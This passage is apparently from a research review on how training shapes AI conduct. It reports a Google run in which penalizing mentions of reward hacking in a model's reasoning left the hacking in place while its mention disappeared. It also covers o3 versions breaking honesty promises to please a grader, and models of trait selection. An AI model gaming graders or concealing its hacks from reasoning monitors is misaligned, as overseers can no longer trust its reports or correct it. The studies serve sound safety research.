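Google observed a different split between words and conduct during training, after its engineers accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google described the episode in October 2026 in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), released alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report.

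| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

By a rough calculation, if the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, a model that began with 100 hacks in a given number of solutions would end with 126. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would fall only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

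A simple example shows why training could have this effect. Suppose a successful hack earns a reward of 1, mentioning the hack reduces that reward by 0.5, and an honest attempt earns 1 but succeeds only 30% of the time. The expected reward is then 1 for hacking silently, 0.5 for hacking openly and 0.3 for an honest attempt. Training favors the silent hack, because a model that stops mentioning the hack avoids the penalty and still gets the reward for hacking.

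In a comparable run, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty could not depend on it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same could happen when a developer rewards a model for stating good values. If the reward depends only on the statements, training may improve them without changing the model's conduct. Google's experiment concerned reasoning about hacks rather than general statements of values, so it supports this concern only indirectly. It also doesn't show that the model ever stored a value against hacking.

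### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may do what its developers want because it shares their aims or because it expects the grader to reward it. In most training tasks, both motives lead to the same action, so the developer can't tell from the model's behavior which motive it has. The cleaning robot's ratings were ambiguous in the same way when removing dirt and making noise always occurred together.

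Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

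The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognize them as a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
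|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise 91% of the time, compared with 76% for the early version. A developer who tested only this case would have concluded that further training made the model more honest. When the documents described the opposite kind of grader, the late version broke its promise in most cases, and its reasoning often acknowledged the conflict.

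Changing the documents moved the late version's rate by 78 points, so their content affected conduct. But the copies followed what they had read about the grader more than what they had read about the developer's wishes. A model can therefore learn a written principle and still treat it mainly as information about what will earn a reward.

The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described harmless preferences such as the type of quotation marks to use. As training continued, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

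A model that seeks a grader's approval has no clear guide when there is no grader because, as Højmark and colleagues note, approval is then undefined. This resembles a missing entry in a table. Developers usually correct a misleading cue by adding training cases in which the cue and the intended goal diverge. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment will also score well on the new cases.

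Reading the model's reasoning would not catch every instance. In a separate set of tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have come without any such discussion.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had a different training run, so both results could be correct. The o3 versions lacked safety training, so their behavior does not measure how often released models seek reward.

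### What varied training favors

Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for studying why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). A trait can be any measurable tendency, such as breaking promises or reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the pressures that training puts on a trait, so that researchers can identify which of them made it spread.

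A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to the same question. In simplified form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w + transmission

Here z measures the trait in a response, and w is how strongly training reinforces that response. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when responses with more of the trait receive more reinforcement. The last term covers changes in the trait that don't come from this selection.

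Suppose 20% of a model's responses have some trait, and training gives those responses a weight of 1.5 and all others a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.1, the covariance between trait and weight is 0.08, and the share with the trait rises by 0.08/1.1, to about 27%. If the advantage stays the same for ten steps, the share reaches about 94%. The trait can spread this way without causing the higher reward, as long as it occurs more often in responses that get one.

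The researchers tested the equation on a model learning to solve math problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity. They held each response's trait score fixed so that only selection could change the average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common. Features with almost no correlation stayed near their starting levels overall.

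Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. If they all use one environment, every update can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are split evenly among 100 environments, at most 10 updates can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

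Doing what the developer intends can also work in every training environment, provided the graders reward it. This may be why varied conversations improved conduct so broadly in the experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Variety weakens narrow tricks, but it doesn't by itself favor doing what the developer intends over seeking the grader's approval. The two strategies earn different rewards only where a grader makes mistakes, and there seeking approval earns more. Adding environments with unreliable graders could therefore strengthen the approval-seeking that the developer hoped to remove, whatever principles the model has learned to state.
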